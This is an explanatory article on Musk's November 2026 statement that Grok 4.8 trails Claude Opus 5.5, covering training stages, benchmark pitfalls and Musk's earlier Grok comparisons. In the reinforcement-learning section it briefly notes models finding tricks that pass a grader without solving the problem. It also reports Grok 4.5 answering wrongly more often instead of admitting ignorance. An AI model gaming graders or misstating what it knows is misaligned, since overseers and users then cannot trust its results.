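# Musk's November 2026 statement that Grok 4.8 trails Claude Opus 5.5

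## What Musk said on 10 November 2026, and the background to it

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI makes Grok, a family of large language models that competes with Anthropic's Claude. These programs learn from text and then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for users. On Tuesday, 10 November 2026, Musk said on X, which he owns, that his next model, Grok 4.8, would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. He praised Opus 5.5 warmly and predicted that a later model, Grok 5, would surpass it.

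### The statement

*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article by 新智元 on the prospects of Grok 5, reports that another user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, and he replied that it was not as good. He called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and added that Grok 5 should be able to surpass it, perhaps after another two or three months. Counted from his reply, that would be between about 10 January and 10 February 2027.

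The headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) quotes two phrases of Musk's English, "Not as Good" and "Opus 5.5 Is a Masterpiece". His forecast is available only in paraphrase, and the versions differ slightly. IBTimes UK reports that Grok 5 "could" overtake Opus 5.5 within months, while 新智元 has "should" and the narrower window. Both versions are hedged, as was his guess in September that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, reported in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

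Grok 4.8 was not on sale when Musk judged it, and SpaceXAI had not finished training it. He said the same day that the model had entered the last stage of its training, that its test scores were rising, and that its current state did not impress him, according to EconoTimes in *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). By "not as good", Musk may have meant the unfinished model he could see that day, or he may have been predicting how the finished one would turn out. The second reading fits better, since the user wanted to know whether Grok 4.8 could win and IBTimes UK reports that it "would" fall short. On that reading, the remark is also a forecast, but a shorter-range one than his forecast for Grok 5.

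Neither the quoted phrases nor 新智元's account of the exchange includes a score. "Not as good" doesn't specify a task, so Musk could have meant that Grok 4.8 trails Opus 5.5 at everything, or that it trails at programming and matches it elsewhere.

Musk's remarks are still some evidence that Grok 4.8 trails Claude Opus 5.5. He can see internal test results that outsiders cannot, and a company's owner seldom gains much by telling customers that a competitor's product is better. But the same reply advertised Grok 5, and low expectations for Grok 4.8 would make a decent launch look like a pleasant surprise. Musk also has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

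### The two companies

Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, later acquired it. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in *Notes on Grok 4.5*, a review from the week of that model's release in July 2026, that SpaceX had absorbed the group and renamed it SpaceXAI. Many news outlets, including EconoTimes, still used the old name in November.

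By the time of that release, SpaceX had also sold shares to the public and bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding software, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). So Musk's statements about Grok now reach the shareholders of a listed company. Cursor also publishes a coding benchmark on which Grok competes with Claude.

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic was also preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in late October that the company had filed the necessary papers, in *AI #192*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI.

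Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 Musk praised, is also a SpaceX customer. SpaceX owns Colossus II, a very large data centre full of the specialised chips used to train and run large models. Citing SpaceX's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 新智元 writes that SpaceX uses Colossus II both to train Grok 5 and to supply Anthropic with computing power under an agreement that covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

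### Opus, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells Claude in several lines, and each line has its own version numbers. Opus is the cheaper line for everyday work. Fable is the most capable line on general sale. Mythos is more capable still, and Anthropic restricts access to it. Version numbers are not comparable across lines, so the higher number does not mean that Opus 5.5 is an improvement on Fable 5.2.

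In mid-2026, Opus 4.8 held first place in a leading ranking of model intelligence for about a week, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, before Anthropic's own Fable 5 overtook it. In July, Musk wrote of Anthropic's upper model lines, "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable," in a post that Zimmermann quoted in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

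On 10 November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was second to Claude Opus 5.5, which was not Anthropic's best model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended it for the hardest and most complex tasks. Musk's reply did not address Fable, because the user had asked only about Opus.

Opus was still the natural model to compare Grok with. Axios reported that when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July, Musk advertised it as an "Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper. Grok and Opus compete for the same buyers, mostly people who want a model to write code or do office work all day and who pay close attention to cost.

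### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training. IT之家 reports Musk as saying that Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion of them. Training has three main stages.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The program slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar,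 facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. But the resulting program only continues documents, so it may well follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developers collect requests paired with the kind of answer they want, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The arithmetic is the same as before, but they use far less text and choose it much more carefully. The model now answers questions and follows instructions. Its weakness is that it imitates, so it will learn to do mediocre work if the examples are mediocre.

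The last stage, reinforcement learning, doesn't use example answers. The model attempts a task, a grader marks the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In one common version, the model tries the same task several times. Suppose it tries eight times to repair a faulty program and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. The two successes score 0.75 above the average, and the six failures score 0.25 below it. Training raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to these differences.

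SpaceXAI did this on a large scale for Grok 4.5. NeuronFeed describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of thousands of tasks, in which automatic graders marked attempts that could run for hours.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores a lot, even though most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. One reason is that tests commonly count a single attempt per task. A model that fixes a certain kind of bug in only two of eight attempts will score about 25% on such bugs. If reinforcement learning raises that to six of eight, the score triples, even if the model has learned no new facts about programming. The other reason is that reinforcement learning rewards habits that pretraining hardly affects, such as checking one's own work, recovering from a mistake partway through a task, or using a tool when guessing would be quicker.

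The gains have limits. When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers must keep finding tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Skill at the training tasks may also fail to carry over to other work, and a model sometimes finds a trick that passes the grader without solving the problem.

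Poor scores early in reinforcement learning would therefore not have determined how good the released Grok 4.8 would be. When he replied, Musk knew the scores were still rising and, unlike anyone outside the company, could see how fast. If he was forecasting the finished model's performance, he expected it to fall short of Opus 5.5.

### How models are compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the usual score is the percentage a model gets right. Some benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. Others are agentic, meaning the model uses tools over many steps to finish a job, for instance by searching a large program, changing it and running the tests.

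Results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, even within one field. For the launch of Grok 4.5, NeuronFeed listed scores on two software engineering tests, which ranked Grok and Fable in opposite orders. On DeepSWE, Fable scored 66.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 62%. On SWE Marathon, Grok 4.5 led with 29%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 26% and Fable with 24%.

Composite indexes are meant to smooth this out by combining several benchmarks into a single number, which is also easy to quote. The simplest kind is a weighted average of the benchmark scores, with weights that add up to 1. The best known composite index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent firm computes from several benchmarks. In August, Axios reported in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that Grok 4.6 scored about the same on this index as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max.

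The number depends on what a firm chooses to count, however, and firms choose differently. Mowshowitz noted that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on one composite index, the ECI, but trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. A firm can also change what it counts. According to Mowshowitz, Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of its index by late October, so a Grok score from August cannot simply be compared with a Claude score from November.

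Models also come with effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. Anthropic added this control to its chat site when it launched Opus 4.8. More reasoning usually improves the answer but always uses more tokens, which cost money. A published score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. In August Musk shared a table showing Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 level at 59 points on Artificial Analysis's separate index for agentic work. Grok ran at "high" and Opus at "max", according to the table in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Each company defines its own settings, so a buyer cannot tell from the labels alone which model reasoned more to reach 59 points.

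Cost per task helps here, because it puts all the models on a common scale. It depends on the price of a token and on the number of tokens a model uses, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it reasons at great length. The day after the tie, Musk shared results from CursorBench, the benchmark from Cursor, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026):

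| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | $2.81 |
| Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 |

The 0.8-point gap between Grok and Opus could easily be due to chance, since a score near 70% on a test of 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference in cost. Opus cost nearly three times as much per task as Grok, and Fable cost about six times as much as Grok. However, the benchmark's publisher belongs to the same group as Grok.

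An invented example shows how much settings and weights can change a ranking. Models A and B each take a coding test and a research test, at both low and high effort. One index weights the tests equally, and another gives coding three quarters of the weight.

| Model and effort setting | Coding | Research | Equal weights | Coding at 75% | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 64 | 56 | 60 | 62 | $1 |
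| B, low | 50 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | $1 |
| A, high | 70 | 60 | 65 | 67.5 | $2 |
| B, high | 62 | 74 | 68 | 65 | $6 |

With equal weights, A leads by five points at low effort and B leads by three at high effort, because B gains more from extra reasoning. If coding counts for three quarters of the score, A leads at high effort too, even though neither model's answers have changed. A buyer with $2 to spend on each task would choose A under either weighting, since B costs $6 per task at high effort.

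The maker of A could truthfully call it "not as good" as B when weighting the tests equally and assuming high effort, while a programmer on a budget could truthfully call A better. Musk's remark about Grok 4.8 is open to the same range of readings. "Not as good" would mean the same thing to every user only if the gap were too wide for any reasonable choice of test or setting to close.

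## Musk's comparisons of Grok with its rivals, July 2025 to August 2026

Musk had been publicly comparing Grok with its rivals for sixteen months when he called Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Opus 5.5. He began by claiming that Grok was in first place. His later comparisons were narrower, and several included concessions, which makes them easier to check.

### Grok 4

xAI unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of 9 July 2025. "This is the smartest AI in the world," Musk said, as Hetzner (2025) reported in Fortune. His estimate kept rising during the broadcast. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, he first placed Grok 4 above almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. A few minutes later it was "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that it was better than Ph.D. level.

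xAI's main evidence was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which it reported the highest score of any model. Outside testers mostly agreed that Grok 4 was in front. Artificial Analysis put it first on its index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, as Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported. It was also the best publicly available model on both editions of ARC-AGI. In that test the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. Recalling similar text doesn't help much, so ARC-AGI comes closer than most benchmarks to what people mean by "smart". On the second edition Grok 4 scored 15.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6%, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article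 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

So "smartest" was defensible in July 2025 if it meant the best scores on reasoning tests, but "Ph.D. level in everything" was not. People can solve ARC-AGI puzzles without special training, and Grok 4 failed five out of six of them. Scientific American also reported user complaints that Grok 4 made simple coding mistakes compared with Claude or Gemini. The day before the launch, Grok had been posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", a problem that no reasoning benchmark would have revealed.

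xAI also sold Grok 4 Heavy for $300 a month, a version in which several agents work on the same problem in parallel and compare their findings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Musk wrote on X that Grok 4 Heavy had already been smarter than GPT-5 two weeks earlier. Published comparisons of GPT-5 with the ordinary Grok 4 were mixed. GPT-5 scored about 10% on the second edition of ARC-AGI, well below Grok 4, but Artificial Analysis put GPT-5 narrowly ahead on its index. Heavy would probably have done better than the ordinary Grok 4, but it also uses far more computing power per question, so the fairer comparison was with GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI also gave extra computing power.

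### Claude Opus 4.5

In September 2025 Musk was still dismissing Anthropic, saying, "Winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic." Zimmermann recalled the remark the following summer.

Three months later, Musk had changed his mind about Anthropic's models, though not yet about the company. On 10 December 2025 he wrote on X that "Opus 4.5 is outstanding" and that Anthropic was doing particularly excellent work in pretraining. In the same post, which LatestLY's *'Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding'* (2025) reproduces, he claimed that Grok won at logic that was not in Opus's pretraining, and he counted software as logic "at scale". As an example, he said Tesla's chip design team preferred Grok even though he had asked them to try Opus.

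The chip designers may well have meant what they told Musk. Companies publish little of their chip design work, so a model can't learn much of it from public text, and one that reasons well from first principles would have an advantage. But the designers were employees of a company Musk runs, and they were telling him whether they preferred his product or a rival's. He gave no scores, and he couldn't know exactly what Anthropic had put into Opus's pretraining.

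ARC-AGI comes closest to a public test of the claim, because its designers keep the scored puzzles private. Its second edition had best supported Musk's boast about Grok 4, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 38% for Opus 4.5, more than twice Grok 4's score in July. xAI had released Grok 4.1 by then, and its best result against Opus was in tool use. AIgazine, a small news site, reports that Grok 4.1 Fast scored 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which a model uses tools to handle simulated customer-support cases, while Opus 4.5 scored 90% and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 93%. That is decent evidence that Grok was competitive at one kind of agentic work, but it has little bearing on how well Grok handled unfamiliar logic.

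### Musk's admissions about the V8 base

Musk had praised Anthropic's pretraining, the stage of training at which his own company was weakest. Pretraining produces a base model, which several releases can share. xAI finished training its V8 base model in December 2025, the month of the Opus 4.5 post. Musk later admitted that V8 had many fundamental flaws, according to TMTPost's June 2026 article *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？*.

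V8, the base model for Grok 4.2 and 4.3, had about 0.5 trillion parameters. According to Coinlive, Musk said that its training data was limited in quality and coverage. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* adds that the data was also mixed in the wrong proportions. Later stages of training can't easily fix such faults, because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on tasks it always fails.

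In March 2026 Musk acknowledged that Grok trailed its rivals, especially in coding, according to *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?*, a blog post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories. That spring he also conceded that xAI had not been built right the first time, according to mtslive's *8/14*, a technology industry newsletter. Almost all of the founding team had left by the start of the year. On 26 May, when a user on X compared Grok unfavourably with ChatGPT and Claude, Musk replied, "What you say is true, but nonetheless our AI will be great," in a post quoted by The American Bazaar (2026). He added that his company was half Anthropic's age and asked people to see where things stood in three years.

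Musk's opinion of Anthropic as a company was also changing. In February he called it "misanthropic" when it announced a valuation of $380 billion. By early May he "was impressed" after meeting its senior leaders, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), which covered SpaceX's agreement to lease computing power to Anthropic. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 later that month, he replied "Nice work" to the announcement, according to TelecomLive's *Elon Musk praises Anthropic's new AI model Opus 4.8*.

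Musk seems to have rated Anthropic's models highly before he had a financial reason to say so. His post about Opus 4.5 came five months before the contract, when he was still attacking Anthropic on other grounds. Some of his later courtesy was probably good manners towards a large customer.

### The V9 base and Cursor's data

SpaceXAI built a new base model, V9, with about 1.5 trillion parameters, to address the faults of V8. Coinlive reports that the company also used cleaner data and better training methods, and designed V9 to run efficiently on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. V8 had used the older Hopper generation.

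SpaceXAI then trained V9 further on data from Cursor, after the main pretraining run and before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Musk called this supplementary training. According to TMTPost, the start-up had collected many records of people doing real programming work with AI. These records can include what finished code on the internet usually lacks, such as the request that led to a change, the failed attempts, and the correction that worked. A coding agent's work follows a similar process.

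It is unclear how much the Cursor data helped. According to Coinlive, Musk was already praising V9's results before the data was added, and SpaceXAI has published no comparison of the model with and without it. TMTPost also pointed out that tripling the parameter count would not by itself explain how Grok had reached the level of Opus, because the earlier model was weak.

SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership on 21 April 2026, along with terms under which SpaceX might buy Cursor. The $60 billion purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing reported in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Some coverage of Grok 4.5 in July described the purchase as complete, but at that point SpaceX had only agreed to buy Cursor.

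### Grok 4.5 and the "Opus-class" claim

In late June, with Grok 4.5 in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, Musk said that early evaluations put it close to Opus and possibly ahead. According to TMTPost, he said that V9 would not necessarily be strong enough to crush every competitor, but that its performance was solid and in the same tier as Opus. TMTPost pointed out that he had not said whether he meant all kinds of work or only coding.

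SpaceXAI released the model on 8 July 2026. Besides calling it "Opus-class", Musk made a more specific comparison that got less attention. Grok 4.5 was "roughly comparable to [Anthropic's] Opus 4.7, but much faster", he wrote, as The Information quoted him. Opus 4.7 was by then one version old. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) gives scores for both Opus versions on several coding benchmarks:

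| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8, max | Opus 4.7, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% | 64.3% |
| SWE Marathon | 29.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0% | 55.75% | 40.12% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53% | 59% | not given |

On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can resolve issues in real software projects, Grok 4.5 scored almost the same as Opus 4.7 and 4.5 points below Opus 4.8. It beat both on three of the other tests, so if anything, Musk's comparison with Opus 4.7 understated Grok 4.5's performance.

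The two DeepSWE results conflict, probably because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, passes it the results and decides when it has finished. In the first test, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own maker's harness. In the second, Datacurve, the company that created the benchmark, ran all the models in the same simple one. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each scored two to four points higher in the second test, while Grok 4.5 scored nine points lower. The benchmark also changed version, so the harness may not be the whole explanation, but a harder test would be unlikely to hurt only Grok. Grok 4.5 probably depended more than its rivals did on software designed around it. Osmani likewise found the results in neutral harnesses "a little softer". The first result is more relevant to someone who uses Grok inside SpaceXAI's own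 coding tool, and the second to a company that plugs Grok into its own system.

The claim about cost had better support. SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* noted. Grok also used far fewer output tokens. By SpaceXAI's count, it averaged 15,954 per SWE-Bench Pro task, compared with 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At those prices, the output for one task costs about 10 cents with Grok and $1.68 with Opus, a ratio of roughly 17 to 1. The gap in total cost would be smaller, because the total includes input tokens, for which Opus's price is only two and a half times Grok's. Grok's prices also double once the input passes 200,000 tokens, which can easily happen in work on a large program.

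Independent tests covered more than coding. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points above Grok 4.3 and fourth behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 were also fairly close on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that produces Elo ratings, with 1543 and 1600 respectively. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders should prefer Opus's work about 58% of the time.

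Musk had also called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" in comparison with its competitors, but one result from Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge counts against that. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Of all the questions, Grok 4.3 answered about 16% wrongly and Grok 4.5 about 26%. Artificial Analysis notes that accuracy and hallucination rate commonly rise together when models get larger.

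"Opus-class" was on the whole a fair description of Grok 4.5, which was somewhat behind the newest Opus overall but ahead of it on some coding tests and much cheaper. Osmani, who had been sceptical of earlier Grok launches, called the description "directionally fair".

On 9 July, the day after Musk's new model launched, a user on X suggested that he could cripple Anthropic by cutting off its computing power. Musk replied that he would not, and added, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic. They are obviously currently the leader in AI." eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) gives the exchange at length. This was his broadest concession of the period, and much broader than the one in November.

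Four days later he wrote that Grok seemed to be accelerating the fastest, "at least for now", according to Basenor's *Grok's Rise, Explained in 5 Points*. A gain of 16 points between two releases gave him some grounds for this, although it's easier to gain quickly from a low start. The qualification was wise, because OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all launched major models within eight days of Grok 4.5. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put at least six models above Grok 4.5 on the index by 17 July.

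### Grok 4.6

By 6 August, Anthropic's new model, Opus 5, ranked first on the index with a score of 63, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when it revised its grading. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), describes improvements at each later stage of training but mentions no new base model. The supplementary training run was longer than Grok 4.5's. It used text written by other models about reasoning and advanced technical subjects, high-quality engineering data, and an improved optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

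For supervised fine-tuning, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write a new set of worked examples across different effort settings, harnesses and subjects, and used automatic checks to remove the bad ones. Training on examples from a better model should improve the results, but the trained model could also pick up any of Grok 4.5's faults that the checks miss. Using examples from many harnesses may also have been meant to fix Grok 4.5's poor performance outside its own harness, though SpaceXAI does not give that as the reason.

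The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on a wider range of agentic tasks than before, including office work, web development, computer-aided design, and tuning kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips.

SpaceXAI set the results beside two rivals:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6, high | Fable 5, max | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 62 | 61 |
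| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1753 | 1741 | 1728 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1577 | 1574 | 1502 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 15.8% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 69.9% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | 61.3% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 65.9% | 70% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 26% | 34.1% | 34.6% |

Grok 4.6 led on the three tests of office and legal work but trailed Fable 5 on all the coding tests, which is surprising because its maker was spending $60 billion on a coding company. Some of the leads were tiny, and the three-point Elo gap on AA-Briefcase is effectively a tie. Still, Grok 4.6 scored about 12 points higher than its predecessor, Grok 4.5, on DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark on which Grok 4.5 had done badly in a neutral harness.

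SpaceXAI's table omits Opus 5, which was first on the index and belonged to the model line Musk had compared Grok with a month earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) included Opus 5 in its own report on Grok 4.6, where Opus 5 scored 63, Fable 5 scored 62, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 61. Opus 5 was also ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two of the tests where Grok led in SpaceXAI's table.

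Grok's two-point deficit on the index was small, and its output tokens still cost about a quarter as much as Opus's, since Opus 5 had the same per-token prices as Opus 4.8. Grok also needed fewer steps on AA-Briefcase, about 53 per task compared with about 103 for Opus 5. Its index score was five points higher than Grok 4.5's, but Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.84 per index task, nearly three times Grok 4.5's $0.31, even though the main token prices had not changed.

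Three days after the launch, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, which he had just finished buying. He told them that he wasn't used to losing and that his AI company had "fallen behind", according to Gizmodo, which cites a report in The Information based on five anonymous insiders. He may have exaggerated somewhat to stress how much he needed his new colleagues, but the remarks match what he had been saying in public since March.

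On X the following week, Musk emphasised Grok's wins, and on 20 August he shared Grok 4.6's tie with Opus 5 on the Agentic Index. The result came from an independent firm, and Opus 5 was Anthropic's best model on that measure. Three agentic tests make up half of the Intelligence Index, according to the weights Artificial Analysis listed in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If Grok matched Opus 5 on that half and was two points behind overall, it must have been about four points behind on the other half, assuming the separate Agentic Index weights the same tests in the same way. The other half consists largely of hard questions in science and general knowledge, and its biggest component is Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 Musk had called Grok the smartest AI in the world because of its results on that exam, while users complained about its coding. A year later, Grok performed best on agentic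 tasks and had lost its lead on exam questions.

Musk's post of 21 August announced that Grok had taken first place on CursorBench, scoring 70.8% at about a third of Opus 5's cost per task. Nine days earlier it had scored 69.9% on the same test, slightly below both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Grok moved into first place because its effort setting was raised from "high" to "extra high", which let it reason for longer. The change was legitimate, since the rivals also ran at their maximum settings.

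SpaceX had owned Cursor, which runs the test, for a week when Musk posted the result. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies could build together, so Cursor had helped make one of the models it was scoring. Even if Cursor didn't favour Grok on purpose, training on its users' work could give Grok an advantage on the kind of task Cursor considers typical. On DeepSWE 1.1, which an outside company runs, Grok 4.6 was clearly behind Fable 5. Grok's cost advantage is more believable than its first place, because Artificial Analysis found a similar cost advantage.

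### How well the comparisons held up

Musk was most accurate when he compared Grok with a particular model or talked about price. His remark that Grok 4.5 roughly equalled Opus 4.7 was accurate or slightly too modest, and "Opus-class" was a fair summary at the time. He was also right that Grok was much cheaper to use. Grok 4 had a good claim to first place on reasoning tests in July 2025, but not to doctoral ability in every subject.

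Musk overstated his case when he claimed that Grok was better in general, which no test had measured. The clearest example is his December 2025 statement that Grok had better logic, because it relied on the preferences of one team at Tesla and results from the best available test suggested the opposite. In August 2026 he made a bolder forecast, which could be checked within weeks, when he told followers that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", as Axios reported.

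Musk had praised Anthropic before November 2026, but it was unusual for him to rank Grok, in a version not yet released, below Opus. In December 2025 he admired Opus 4.5 but claimed that Grok was better at something. In July 2026 he called Anthropic the leader in AI and conceded first place to Mythos and Fable, but still placed Grok level with Opus.

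## September 2026: Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 are released a day apart

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on Monday, 21 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the next day. They were still the newest Grok and Opus models on sale when Musk compared the two lines in November, so the gap between them is a good guide to how much Grok 4.8 would have had to improve on Grok 4.7 to catch up.

### The delay and the length penalty

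Grok 4.7 was due on 12 September, but that day Musk postponed it by a few days, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), a short Chinese news item. He said SpaceXAI might have penalised long answers too heavily during reinforcement learning, making the model give up too early on hard problems.

A length penalty subtracts a little reward for every token the model writes. Without one, reinforcement learning tends to make answers steadily longer, because extra reasoning sometimes helps and isn't penalized. SpaceXAI had a particular reason to keep answers short, since low cost was Grok's main advantage.

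An invented example shows how the penalty can go wrong. Suppose the model earns 1 for solving a task and loses 0.02 for every thousand tokens. On a hard task, it can either spend 60,000 tokens for a 50% chance of solving it or give up after 2,000. The table gives the reward for each outcome under this penalty and under one a tenth as large.

| Outcome | Penalty of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
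| Tries and succeeds | -0.20 | 0.88 |
| Tries and fails | -1.20 | -0.12 |
| Average for trying | -0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gives up after 2,000 tokens | -0.04 | -0.004 |

With the larger penalty, giving up scores much higher than trying. It scores higher than even a successful attempt, because the penalty for the 60,000 tokens exceeds the reward for the solution. The model therefore learns to give up on a task it could have solved half the time. With the smaller penalty, trying is clearly better. The two choices score equally at a penalty of about 0.0086 per thousand tokens.

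The fault is hard to notice on easier tasks. A task that takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time still earns 0.80 on average under the larger penalty, so the model keeps solving such tasks concisely.

A heavy penalty also discourages a model from checking its work. Suppose checking takes another 10,000 tokens and raises the chance of success on the hard task from 50% to 60%. The check adds 0.10 to the expected reward. The larger penalty subtracts 0.20 for the extra tokens, and the smaller one subtracts 0.02, so only the model trained with the smaller penalty would learn to check.

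Lowering the penalty doesn't fix the model immediately, because the tendency to give up is already in its parameters. Developers have to train it further, but it rarely attempts hard tasks, so it produces few successes to learn from. The delay lasted nine days.

### Grok 4.7 at launch

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a model that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its work more carefully. An excessive length penalty would have suppressed both behaviors, but SpaceXAI did not mention the penalty. It credited a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete.

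The company also trained Grok 4.7 to work within Grok Bot, its agent app for carrying out users' tasks. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the app's software around the model can divide a complex job among several agents, which work in parallel and check one another's output.

SpaceXAI published these scores:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7, extra high | Grok 4.6, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Fable 5.1, max |
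|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 71.0% (at high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (long office projects) | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
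| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor on every benchmark in the table. Part of the improvement may come from the effort setting, since most of the table compares Grok 4.7 at "extra high" with Grok 4.6 at "high". The exception is DeepSWE, where both models ran at "high" and Grok 4.7 still gained almost six points. Its Terminal-Bench score nearly doubled, which would be expected if it no longer abandoned long tasks, though the larger base model could have had the same effect.

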